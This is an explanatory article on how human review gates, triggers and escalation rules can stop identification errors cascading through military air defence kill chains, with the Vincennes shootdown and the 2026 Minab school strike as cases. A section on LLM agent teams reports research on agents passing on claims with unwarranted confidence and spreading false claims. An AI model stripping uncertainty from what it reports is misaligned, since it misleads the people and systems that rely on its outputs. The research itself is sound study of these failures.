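# How Human Review Can Stop Cascading Failures in Military Automated Systems

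## The chain from detection to firing, and where people stand in it

Air defence systems detect aircraft and missiles, track them and, when a commander or a preset rule allows it, shoot them down. Warships carry them, and armies place them beside airfields and cities. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) counts at least 89 states that operate them. Computers have shared the work since the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network turned reports from radars around the edge of the continental United States into tracks and showed operators which defences could reach each target. The operators then ordered the attack, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Later systems took over more of the sequence. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a warship combat system that runs "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets at once. The Army's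 Patriot, a mobile missile battery, does a similar job on land.

Each automated step in such a system uses the previous step's output, so a wrong label or an outdated record can lead to an attack on the wrong target. Human review protocols are meant to stop these errors from spreading. They specify when a person must examine the machine's output, who decides doubtful cases, and what halts firing. Each rule applies at particular points in the engagement chain, the eight steps from detecting an object to firing on it and checking the result. American officers often call it the kill chain.

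### One aircraft, eight steps

Suppose an unidentified aircraft is flying towards a cruiser at two in the morning. The U.S. Navy's *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a training manual for sailors, tells a story like this from the position of the Tactical Action Officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons when the captain is absent. Detection begins when a receiver picks up a radar transmission from the aircraft's direction, before the ship's own radar has found anything. A computer compares the transmission with a stored library of known emitters, and an alarm sounds. The officer informs the captain. Moments later the ship's search radar gets a faint return at the limit of its range, and the two sources together give a position.

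A track is the system's running record of a detected object's number, position, speed, height and assigned identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), an American doctrine manual replaced by a new edition in 2023, requires either a machine process or an operator to evaluate a radar return before it becomes a track. The machine can also merge several sources into one track. The U.S. Navy's *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes the Ship Self-Defense System, which builds composite tracks from radars, electronic receivers and identification equipment.

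The track may also come from another unit's sensors. Ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks and identities over data links such as Link 16, so a crew may be looking at an aircraft that its own radar never detected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' combat system manuals, covers both remote and local tracks. The Joint Chiefs warn that two crews looking at the same track may see different identity information because their data links and displays handle the messages differently.

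Identification is the third step, and the evidence for it is often thin. The quickest tool is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders and the sets that query them can fail. The Joint Chiefs count IFF, visual recognition and knowledge of where the aircraft took off as positive identification. Without these, operators rely on procedure. They presume an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the agreed routes and heights, and may presume it is hostile if it strays and nothing else identifies it. Another shortcut, formation assessment, assigns one aircraft's identity to others flying with it.

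Aegis and Patriot can also assign identities automatically. That saves time in a crowded sky, but the same manual lists friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidental protection of an enemy as the possible results of a mistake. When people do this work, the job standards of the U.S. Navy (2025) have a junior petty officer recommend a classification for an air contact and a petty officer two grades higher make it. The right to assign an identity is called identification authority. The commander of a joint force normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, who can delegate it further down.

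To assess the threat, the computer projects the aircraft's path and compares it with the zones in which the system may fire. Planners draw up these zones based on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them by preset parameters. The crew meanwhile consults the rules of engagement. These are directives in which a military authority sets out when its forces may start or continue fighting, according to the definition repeated in the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*.

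Weapon assignment then pairs the aircraft with a missile, gun or fighter that can reach it. At this point, an officer with commit authority may order a battery to follow and target the aircraft. Permission to shoot comes from whoever holds engagement authority, the right to decide that a weapon will be used against a particular threat. The Joint Chiefs treat these as separate decisions even where one unit holds both powers. Who holds engagement authority depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, a missile battery may decide for itself whether to engage an incoming ballistic missile, while a sector commander or someone higher normally decides whether to engage an enemy aircraft.

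After someone authorises the shot, the machine does nearly everything. A Patriot missile flies towards an intercept point that the computer calculated before launch and takes corrections by radio on the way. In the Navy's scenario, a proximity fuze sets off the warhead. The last step is to check the result. The ship's radar follows the target as it falls into the sea, the receiver goes quiet, and a sailor reports the damage. Crews need this check to decide whether to fire again, but it only confirms the hit and can't show whether the target was correctly identified.

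### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

The same equipment can run this chain with more or less human involvement. The U.S. Army's 1987 Patriot manual describes separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore approve every launch by hand while relying on identifications made by the system. Mode names differ between manuals, so it helps to ask what happens in each mode when the operator does nothing.

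| Mode | Machine's part | Person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks | Selects the target and orders fire | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Also ranks threats, assigns a weapon and recommends firing | Approves or refuses | No shot |
| Automatic, supervised | Fires within preset limits | Watches and can veto | The weapon fires |
| Automatic, unsupervised | Fires within preset limits | None at the moment of firing | The weapon fires |

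In the usual vocabulary, the first two rows have a human in the loop, the third has a human on the loop, and the fourth has the human out of the loop. Bode and Watts sometimes draw the line differently. On a five-level scale they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, a person who only approves a target the program picked is "on the loop", and a person must weigh the target or choose from a list to be in it. They argue that when a system works at machine speed, required approval can shrink into a veto with a time limit. The usual definition is still better for writing rules, because anyone can verify whether a weapon can fire without a person's consent, but that consent may give the person very little control.

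The value of human review depends heavily on how much time there is for it. If a ship first tracks an aircraft at 100 kilometres, closing at 250 metres per second, and has to hit it before it comes within 20 kilometres, the aircraft takes 320 seconds to cover that distance. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 20 seconds to reach the meeting point, so the crew has 300 seconds for everything from identification to approval. If a missile comes over the horizon at 25 kilometres, flying at 900 metres per second, and has to be hit before it comes within 5 kilometres, it covers the distance in 22 seconds. The interceptor needs 5 of them, which leaves the crew 17. These speeds and distances are only illustrative, but in five minutes a person can ask another ship what it has on its radar, while in 17 seconds they can do little more than press a button.

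By about 2020, the U.S. Army allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire, while crews typically engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode, according to the journalist Kelsey Atherton in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. This arrangement is sensible, but the mode depends on how the system classifies the target, so an aircraft misclassified as a ballistic missile can be engaged in automatic mode.

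With automatic fire, people make their decision in advance. They give prior authorisation, which permits the system to fire automatically within stated limits of place, time and target type. Navy crews do this by entering what the U.S. Department of Defense calls doctrine, a set of instructions that selects and adjusts the combat system's automatic reactions. Whether prior authorisation is enough is one of the questions behind Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

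### Two ways to be wrong

A crew facing an unknown aircraft can fire on a friendly, civilian or otherwise unlawful target (a wrongful engagement) or fail to fire in time on a real threat (a missed engagement). Better sensors or more time can reduce both errors, but when the evidence and time available are fixed, a rule that makes one error less likely usually makes the other more likely.

The Joint Chiefs write that a commander facing many simultaneous attacks by aircraft and cruise missiles may have to accept weaker identification and more friendly fire to keep a "leaker" from getting through. The choice between their modes of control involves the same trade-off. Centralised control, in which a battery must request permission for each track, keeps down the risk to friendly aircraft. Decentralised control, in which the battery acts and its superiors step in only by exception, raises the chance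 of hitting an enemy as soon as it comes within range. A separate setting, the weapons control status, limits what units may fire at. They may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly under "free", only at what they have identified as hostile under "tight", and only in self-defence or on a direct order under "hold".

In the first 30 days of combat in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to a Defense Science Board task force cited by Brookings. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a rate assumed here only for illustration, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of all missile alarms (4.1 out of 13.1) would then have come from aircraft, almost all of them friendly. Firing on every alarm would have stopped the nine missiles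 but also shot down four aircraft, and the only way to spare all four by a fixed rule would have been to hold fire every time and let the missiles land. Patriot crews actually shot down two allied jets in that campaign.

Failing to fire at a real threat can also kill people. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, recounts how a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile in 1991. The missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of all the American service members killed in the Gulf War. Software caused that failure, but human review can lead to misses too. In a passage that the U.S. Air Force reprints in its doctrine, the analyst Benjamin Lambeth describes how an overloaded approval process in Afghanistan lengthened the time from finding a target to striking it, so fast-moving targets sometimes escaped.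 His cases concern air strikes, where a miss usually means a lost opportunity, but a ship under missile attack can be lost if it fails to stop the missile.

Research on automation in air defence tends to focus on wrongful shootdowns. All five failures that Bode and Watts examine in depth are shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. The choice is understandable because these cases had public inquiries, but when an automatic system stops a missile, there is no accident to investigate. Evidence drawn only from accidents will make automation look worse, and the drawbacks of human review look smaller, than a full count of successes and failures would.

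### Why a small error grows

A cascading failure is an error at one step that later steps accept as input and carry forward, until the whole system does something that none of its parts was meant to do. This can happen even when every later step works as designed. In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, Vuletić (2026) imagines a program that classes ambiguous sensor data as hostile movement. The classification goes onto shared displays, and commanders at several levels base their own decisions on it before anyone has explored another reading. The article is a conceptual argument without data, but the danger was shown to be real in 1988, when an American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

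There are three competing explanations for such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some accidents are "normal", meaning that the structure of a system makes them unavoidable. He pointed to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly that a small mishap grows before anyone can step in. *Machine Failing* explains that, on this argument, the two properties call for opposite remedies. Tight coupling requires central authority to make the response fast and uniform, while complexity requires local people who know the equipment and can improvise, and no organisation can fully provide both. A false alarm in 1979 fits this pattern. Training data entered the American missile warning computers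 at the same time as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist.

Perrow's theory should worry anyone who designs safeguards, because each added check is one more part that can interact with the rest. The theory is also hard to refute, because a system that has run safely for decades may not have had its accident yet.

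Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some crews do run complex, tightly coupled technology with excellent safety records, and they cite the U.S. Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers as their main military examples. They credit habits such as deferring to the most experienced person present and studying every failure. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma is that authority in these organisations can shift between central and local as the situation demands. *Machine Failing* notes that experienced operators in such organisations even have some freedom to get round bureaucratic procedure, which is hard to reconcile with a protocol built on compulsory steps. The example may also apply less well to missile crews, because a flight deck crew constantly practises its real task, while a missile crew may go through a whole deployment without one hostile track.

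In a 2011 account summarised by Vuletić, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies software accidents, treats safety as a problem of control over the whole system. Neither reliable parts nor careful individuals can guarantee safety. An accident happens when nothing in the system enforces a limit needed for safety. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the situation. If that model no longer matches the facts, the controller will give dangerous commands without malfunctioning. Automation changes who has which information and who can make which decisions, so it moves risk around rather than simply removing it.

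*Machine Failing*, which draws on her work, also looks for causes in the years before a weapon enters service. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions affecting safety were made during the concept stage of development. It criticizes the two older theories for considering only what happens after delivery. Its example is Dhahran, where specialists knew of the fault and had written a correction, so the failure was hardly an unforeseeable interaction. Better habits in the battery would not have prevented it either.

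Leveson's account is the most useful of the three for designing a review protocol, because it replaces a general worry with questions that can be answered at each step: which limit must hold, who enforces it, and what does that person know at the time? Perrow's account is still a good reason to keep safeguards few and simple. The high-reliability research is mostly relevant to training and to giving the reviewer enough standing to refuse.

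### The parts of a protocol

A protocol of this kind has six parts, and military doctrine already contains rough versions of several. The central part is the review gate, a point in the chain where the process stops until a person has examined and approved the output. Centralised control is a gate placed before firing. Gates can also be placed earlier, for instance where a track is first labelled hostile.

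No crew can review everything, so a protocol needs triggers. These are conditions set in advance, such as conflicting sensor data, that send a case to a gate or to a higher authority. The Joint Chiefs ask units to resolve all ambiguities about a track and its identity before firing, as far as time allows. Triggers make that request specific by defining which ambiguities require review.

Independent checks test an output against evidence that was not used to produce it. The U.S. Air Force applies a related idea when it insists that no single node carry all identification data. An escalation rule specifies which cases move to a higher authority, to whom, by when, and what happens if nobody answers. The default is what the system or crew does when no decision arrives in time. For example, under doctrine, the commander of a battery that loses all contact with headquarters takes over full responsibility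 and works from the existing rules of engagement, the last weapons control status and any directives already received, all of which may be out of date.

Stop orders are the remaining part of the chain. A superior monitoring a battery under decentralised control can stop it from attacking a friendly aircraft if they notice the mistake and the message gets through before launch. A suspension rule depends less on luck because a preset condition, such as a reported hit on a friendly aircraft, halts all further engagements until a named person restarts them.

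## How one wrong label spreads

An identification error can grow in several ways as it moves down the engagement chain. A probability becomes a label that omits the uncertainty, and later steps use that label as input. Another unit receives the label and sends it back, and it is mistaken for new evidence. People then interpret new data to fit the label. All of this happened in some form on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

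### A probability becomes a label

Identification evidence usually supports a degree of belief, but a display offers only a few categories, so the system needs a threshold to decide which category to show. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe the simplest case, a system that shows a green light when a value is above 50 per cent and a red light otherwise. If the value drifts between 49 and 51, the light flips back and forth. Designers can steady it with hysteresis, using one threshold to switch a label on and a lower one to switch it off. For example, a track might be labelled hostile at 60 per cent and lose that label only below 40. This stops the flicker but keeps a wrong label on the screen for longer after the evidence has started to point against it.

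A label does more damage by hiding uncertainty than by flickering. Suppose a computer calculates a 60 per cent chance that an aircraft is hostile but displays only "hostile". New evidence then arrives that is four times as likely if the aircraft is harmless as if it is hostile. An officer who had seen the 60 per cent figure would divide the odds of 3 to 2 by four and lower the estimate to 27 per cent. An officer who had taken the label to mean 99 per cent would lower it only to 96 per cent, and would probably fire.

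*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) examines the same loss in AI agents, programs built on language models that hand work to one another. An agent may have weighed several readings of a situation, but its message contains only the one it chose. The next agent can't see the rejected alternatives or how weak the evidence was, so it may act with more confidence than the evidence supports.

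The obvious remedy is to send the uncertainty along with the label. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems that attach a confidence estimate to each message, and how that estimate can become separated from the claim it refers to. In air defence, "80 per cent" might mean that an operator is fairly sure they read a transponder code correctly, but a crew on another ship could take it as the chance that the aircraft is hostile. Each message therefore needs to include both the number and the claim. Even then, a crew with 17 seconds will not study percentages, so the number is more useful as a trigger that sends any hostile label below a set confidence to a review gate.

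### Later steps build on it

The threat ranking, the choice of weapon and the crew's permission to fire can all depend on a track's label. Under "tight" weapons control, for example, relabelling a track as hostile makes it a permitted target. Later steps seldom recheck identity. A program that assigns missiles has no evidence about who is in the aircraft, so if an airliner is labelled hostile, the program can assign a missile to it as accurately as it would to a bomber.

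A wrong label is hard to trace afterwards because the final order may never mention it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of errors among AI agents, gives a definition that would help an accident investigator. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. The second test covers an order to fire on "track 4131" that depends entirely on a transponder reply nobody has mentioned in the last minute.

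Larwood and colleagues recommend doing this tracing before a system enters service. Analysts diagram each exchange between people and machines, list how its output could be wrong, and trace each fault back to its causes and forward to its effects. The arrangement of steps can dampen a fault or amplify it. A flickering output does little harm if the next step applies hysteresis, but two unstable steps in a row can make the instability worse. They give a worked example from air traffic control but no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how many real faults the method would find.

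### One report, counted three times

Data links create a further problem, which Bayes' rule makes easy to see. In its odds form, the rule says:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the aircraft were hostile than if it were harmless. Suppose that one in ten aircraft in a given situation is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. If a ship then receives a report with a likelihood ratio of nine, the odds become 9 to 9, which means a 50 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile.

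Now suppose the ship shares its suspicion over the link. A second ship, which has no evidence of its own, adopts the label and reports the track as hostile. The first ship mistakes this report for independent evidence and multiplies by nine again.

| Times the ship counts the report | Odds of hostile | Chance of hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Once | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Twice | 9 to 1 | 90% |
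| Three times | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

Only one observation exists, so the right answer is still 50 per cent. The rule is sound, but it requires the likelihood ratio of the second report given the first, which is one for a copy. Many reports fall between a copy and an independent observation. If the second ship had picked up the same transponder reply on its own receiver, its report would rule out a faulty receiver on the first ship but not a misleading reply. The ratio might then be two, and the answer 67 per cent. Larwood and colleagues warn that AI systems based on Bayesian inference can likewise give an input more weight because they receive it repeatedly.

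One remedy is to tag each report with the sensor, unit and time of the original observation, so that a receiver that already has the observation can ignore the copy. Tags work well for exact copies but less well once a unit has blended several reports into one track, because the track then has many origins and the list of them grows with every exchange. Tags also don't help when people repeat a label aloud.

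Corrections need as much care as labels because they can be lost in transmission. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) simulates agents that broadcast their beliefs over a shared channel, where the chance of losing a message is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a base loss rate p and n simultaneous senders. With a base rate of 10 per cent and five senders, the channel loses 41 per cent of messages. A unit on such a link could easily receive "hostile" and miss the retraction, so the sender should repeat the retraction until every receiver acknowledges it.

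Where tags are missing, a computer can combine reports with a method that makes no assumption about how much they overlap. The best known is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. A covariance is a set of numbers that describes how large an estimate's error is likely to be in each direction. If two position estimates have covariances A and B, ordinary fusion gives a combined covariance C by the formula

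C⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹

The inverse of a covariance measures information, so this formula adds up the information in the two reports, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

C⁻¹ = wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹, with w between 0 and 1

The computer combines the positions using the same weights and picks the w that makes the resulting error smallest. If neither input's accuracy is overstated, the result's accuracy isn't either, however much the inputs overlap.

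Suppose one radar has a typical error of 10 metres east to west and 100 metres north to south, and a second radar has the reverse. Ordinary fusion gives an estimated error of about 10 metres in both directions, and covariance intersection gives about 14. If the second report is instead a copy of the first, ordinary fusion wrongly reduces the estimated errors to 7 and 71 metres, while covariance intersection correctly leaves them at 10 and 100.

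A related rule for identities averages the logarithms of the odds. If two ships each report 50 per cent, the combined estimate is also 50 per cent, which is right if one has copied the other. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 90 per cent, and the cautious rule discards the information that would have justified firing. Using it everywhere would make missed engagements more likely. It makes more sense to tag each report with its origin wherever the equipment allows, and to keep the cautious rule for reports that arrive without a history. Neither method can detect an error in the original observation.

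### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz that morning. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) recounts that President Reagan had widened the Navy's rules of engagement that spring to let its ships attack Iranian warships caught attacking neutral merchant vessels. Flight 655 took off for Dubai during the fight, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

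*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) is the main source for what followed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers. In the table, times are local, distances are in nautical miles, and heights come from the tapes.

| Time | Distance and height | In the ship's combat information centre | What could have interrupted it |
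|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just airborne | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" | A default that leaves identity open |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule | A trigger for flights running late |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning | – |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor announces a possible F-14, and an operator tags the track "F-14" | A trigger for conflicting IFF data, leading to a review gate |
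| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles | An escalation rule; an independent check with another ship |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire | – |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | The crew reports falling height, and the captain decides to fire | An independent check of the height |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Two missiles leave the ship | A stop order, with about 20 seconds left |

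The operator applied the first label by default as the aircraft crossed the coast, under an instruction that censors removed from the public version of the report. Recent experience seemed to support the label. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. A crew that based its expectations on past challenges would start out far more suspicious than one that based them on all the air traffic over the Gulf.

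The F-14 label came from an IFF error. Any aircraft's transponder can reply in Mode III, while Mode II is military. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His IFF set accepted replies only from a certain distance, which did not change as the aircraft moved unless he adjusted it by hand. The set was therefore still accepting replies from the airport when it received a Mode II reply with a code that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

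The ship had the evidence to catch this error. Throughout the flight, its main computer held only a Mode III code for the track. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again after the announcement and also got only Mode III. So more than three minutes before the captain decided to fire, one console's reading conflicted with both the computer's record and a repeat test. A trigger that detected this conflict would have sent the label to a review gate while there was still time to examine it, and no later point offered as good a chance. Fogarty recommended changing the equipment so that the window would follow the selected track.

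Instead, the label spread by voice. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuits, and several people remembered hearing it. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, wrote in his review of the report that the captain's chief air defence adviser had treated the supervisor's and the coordinator's reports as confirming an F-14. Both reports depended on the same stray reply, so the adviser counted it twice, as in the Bayes example. The double counting happened within one room, without a data link.

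At 10:21 the adviser reported an F-14 to the task force commander and asked whether he agreed with the plan to fire. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable real-time link, so he could not check the report. He later gave the F-14 identification as one of his reasons for agreeing, so his approval gave the label more authority without adding any evidence. An escalation rule could require the ship to send its observations along with its conclusion. In this case, those would have been both IFF results and the aircraft's altitude over the last minute.

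The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft and had better evidence. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it was emitting no military radar signals. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a "Haj" flight, their name for the regular service from Bandar Abbas, but the officer they said they had told did not remember this. An observer described people shouting about a commercial airliner. These witnesses gave their accounts after they knew the outcome, which may have sharpened their memories. Still, if a rule had required the Vincennes to ask a second ship for its own assessment, following it would have taken one radio call.

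Meanwhile, the crew of the Vincennes interpreted new facts to fit the label. The aircraft emitted no fighter radar, but F-14s can fly with their radar off. It was three or four miles from the centre of the air corridor, which the captain considered unusual for an airliner. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but the ship's large screen showed it as a single line. The aircraft did not answer warnings, some of which now addressed it as an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy taking off and dealing with two air traffic controllers to listen to the distress frequency. These facts were almost as likely for an airliner as for a fighter (likelihood ratios close to one). When one officer stood up and suggested it was a commercial aircraft, the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement, but the crew kept the label.

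The captain, Will Rogers, held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no matching radar signals. He was also fighting the gunboats with a jammed gun, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment to the floor.

### The argument over the falling height

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the coordinator began repeatedly reporting that it was descending. The tapes show that it climbed continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The computer had the correct altitude, but the officers trusted each other instead, which is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

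Drawing on Navy medical specialists, Fogarty suggested that the coordinator, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already believed was happening, an error known as "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also allowed for a simpler mistake, in which the coordinator may have called out decreasing distances and others mistook them for altitudes.

Rogers later offered another explanation. The Vincennes had first numbered the aircraft 4474, and the Sides had numbered it 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 was then reassigned to an American military aircraft far away over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in that number and read him data for the wrong aircraft.

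Fogarty had ruled out a track mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but Rogers's point concerns 4474. The investigation's own timeline shows that at 10:22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the airliner, which never went faster than about 385. Those speeds are close to 448 knots, which makes Rogers's account plausible as a partial explanation. However, a five-second lookup does not easily explain the reports of descent that continued for another minute.

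*Machine Failing* disputes the psychological explanation and puts more weight on the design of the displays. Aegis did not alert operators when it changed a track number. It also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had argued for a climb or descent indicator in the 1970s. His managers objected that space on the display was limited, that operators already had too much information, and that the radar's beam might make the calculation unreliable. The two explanations are compatible, since operators rely more on their expectations when a display is hard to read. The design explanation is more useful for a protocol, because adding such an indicator is easier than keeping a crew from forming expectations.

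The reviewers also disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", and noted that the adviser could have checked it by glancing at the console in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report was decisive, since only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. The tapes cannot settle this, because the display system kept no recoverable record of what the captain and his closest advisers had on their consoles.

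If Crowe was right, correcting the IFF error would not have saved Flight 655, and the decisive mistake was the default applied in the first minute. In that case, a protocol that reviewed only the later, more specific label would have come too late. This is a good reason to make "unknown" a separate status with no presumption that the track is hostile, although in a real attack the crew would have to spend some of its few minutes moving the track out of that status.

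The F-14 label also persisted after the attack. At 10:49 the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. Its written report at eight that evening still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet, although the task force had by then learned that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. Fogarty traced that figure to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. That August, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe's first public account had also described a diving aircraft outside its air corridor. Checking the result, the final step of the engagement chain, therefore needs evidence from someone other than the crew that fired.

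### Errors between cooperating AI agents

Researchers can rerun a task with one input changed when they study teams of AI agents, which no armed force can do with the Vincennes incident. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in teams that answered questions requiring several Wikipedia passages. They tested three Qwen models in six team layouts. When every agent that received the shared input got the same wrong fact, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the layouts, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent got it.

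The comparison is not quite even, because the shared error gave more agents bad information. It still suggests that a team can often absorb one member's mistake if the others have good information, and that an error in the information they all share removes that protection. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points to the shared error. The size of the loss also depended on the team's layout. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh layout but only from 34 to 28 per cent in one built around rounds of feedback.

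Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the team's outputs. Choosing the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43 per cent of the time. Their own method, which first subtracted the change each agent had inherited from the agents before it, was correct 77 per cent of the time. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, because the most conspicuous error may not be the first. On the Vincennes, the height reports were the most conspicuous error, but the IFF mistake came three minutes earlier.

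Xie and colleagues paint a darker picture of single errors. In their experiments, one false claim could spread through most of a team as agents kept reusing one another's messages. Part of the difference from the Qwen results is in what they measured, since a team can repeat a false claim widely and still sometimes give the right final answer. Their model says that a new error grows when

β × ρ > δ

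Here β is the chance that an agent adopts a false claim from a message it reads, and δ is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round. ρ measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because an error can pass to the end but cannot circulate. In a group where every agent reads all the others, ρ is one less than the number of agents.

For decentralised teams, the researchers' fitted values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ. For example, in a group of five, the left side would be 0.37 × 4, or 1.48. Because δ is a probability, it cannot exceed one, so no amount of later correction would stop the early growth in such a group. To stop it, designers would have to make the agents less ready to adopt claims or cut some of the connections between them. By the same reasoning, a review gate that blocks a wrong label before it goes out over a data link should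 do more good than one that looks for wrong labels afterwards.

Xie and colleagues also tested a software layer that, like origin tags, recorded where each claim came from, and that intervened when an error began to spread. It prevented the error from taking hold by the end in at least 89 per cent of runs. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures success in more detail by following planted errors through chains of agents and recording whether each agent corrects, preserves, weakens or amplifies them. Exercise planners could score crews the same way.

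These percentages should not be used in a safety estimate for an air defence system, because the agents exchanged text, while a missile battery combines radar measurements, fixed rules and trained people. The experimenters also chose the errors and knew the right answers. The importance of shared inputs and feedback loops depends less on these details, because both arise from who receives information from whom. An exercise with planted track errors could measure whether crews drop false claims more readily than language models do, which is still an open question.

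## Old records and undetected faults in the inputs

The crew of the Vincennes could have found their mistake by checking the label against the ship's own computer. An error already in the input data is harder to catch, because the planner, the lawyer and the commander all start from the same wrong data. Each can do their job correctly and still approve an attack on the wrong target.

Extra reviews may not help. If an analyst would confirm "military base" whether or not the building has become a school, the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of one. By Bayes' rule, it is then no evidence that the building is still a base, and ten such confirmations add no more evidence than one. The American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, seems to have followed several reviews of this kind.

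### The strike on the Minab school

The strike took place on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day in Iran and the first day of the American and Israeli war on the country. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., according to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many children were still waiting when the first missile hit. In testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, a teacher who survived said the first explosion came at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later.

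Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission gave the same two figures and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Higher figures come mostly from early Iranian announcements. In March, Amnesty International (2026) put the dead at 168, the total Iranian state media had reported. In April, the local prosecutor lowered the official count to 156, including a foetus. The most reliable figure is 157 because it is based on a list of names.

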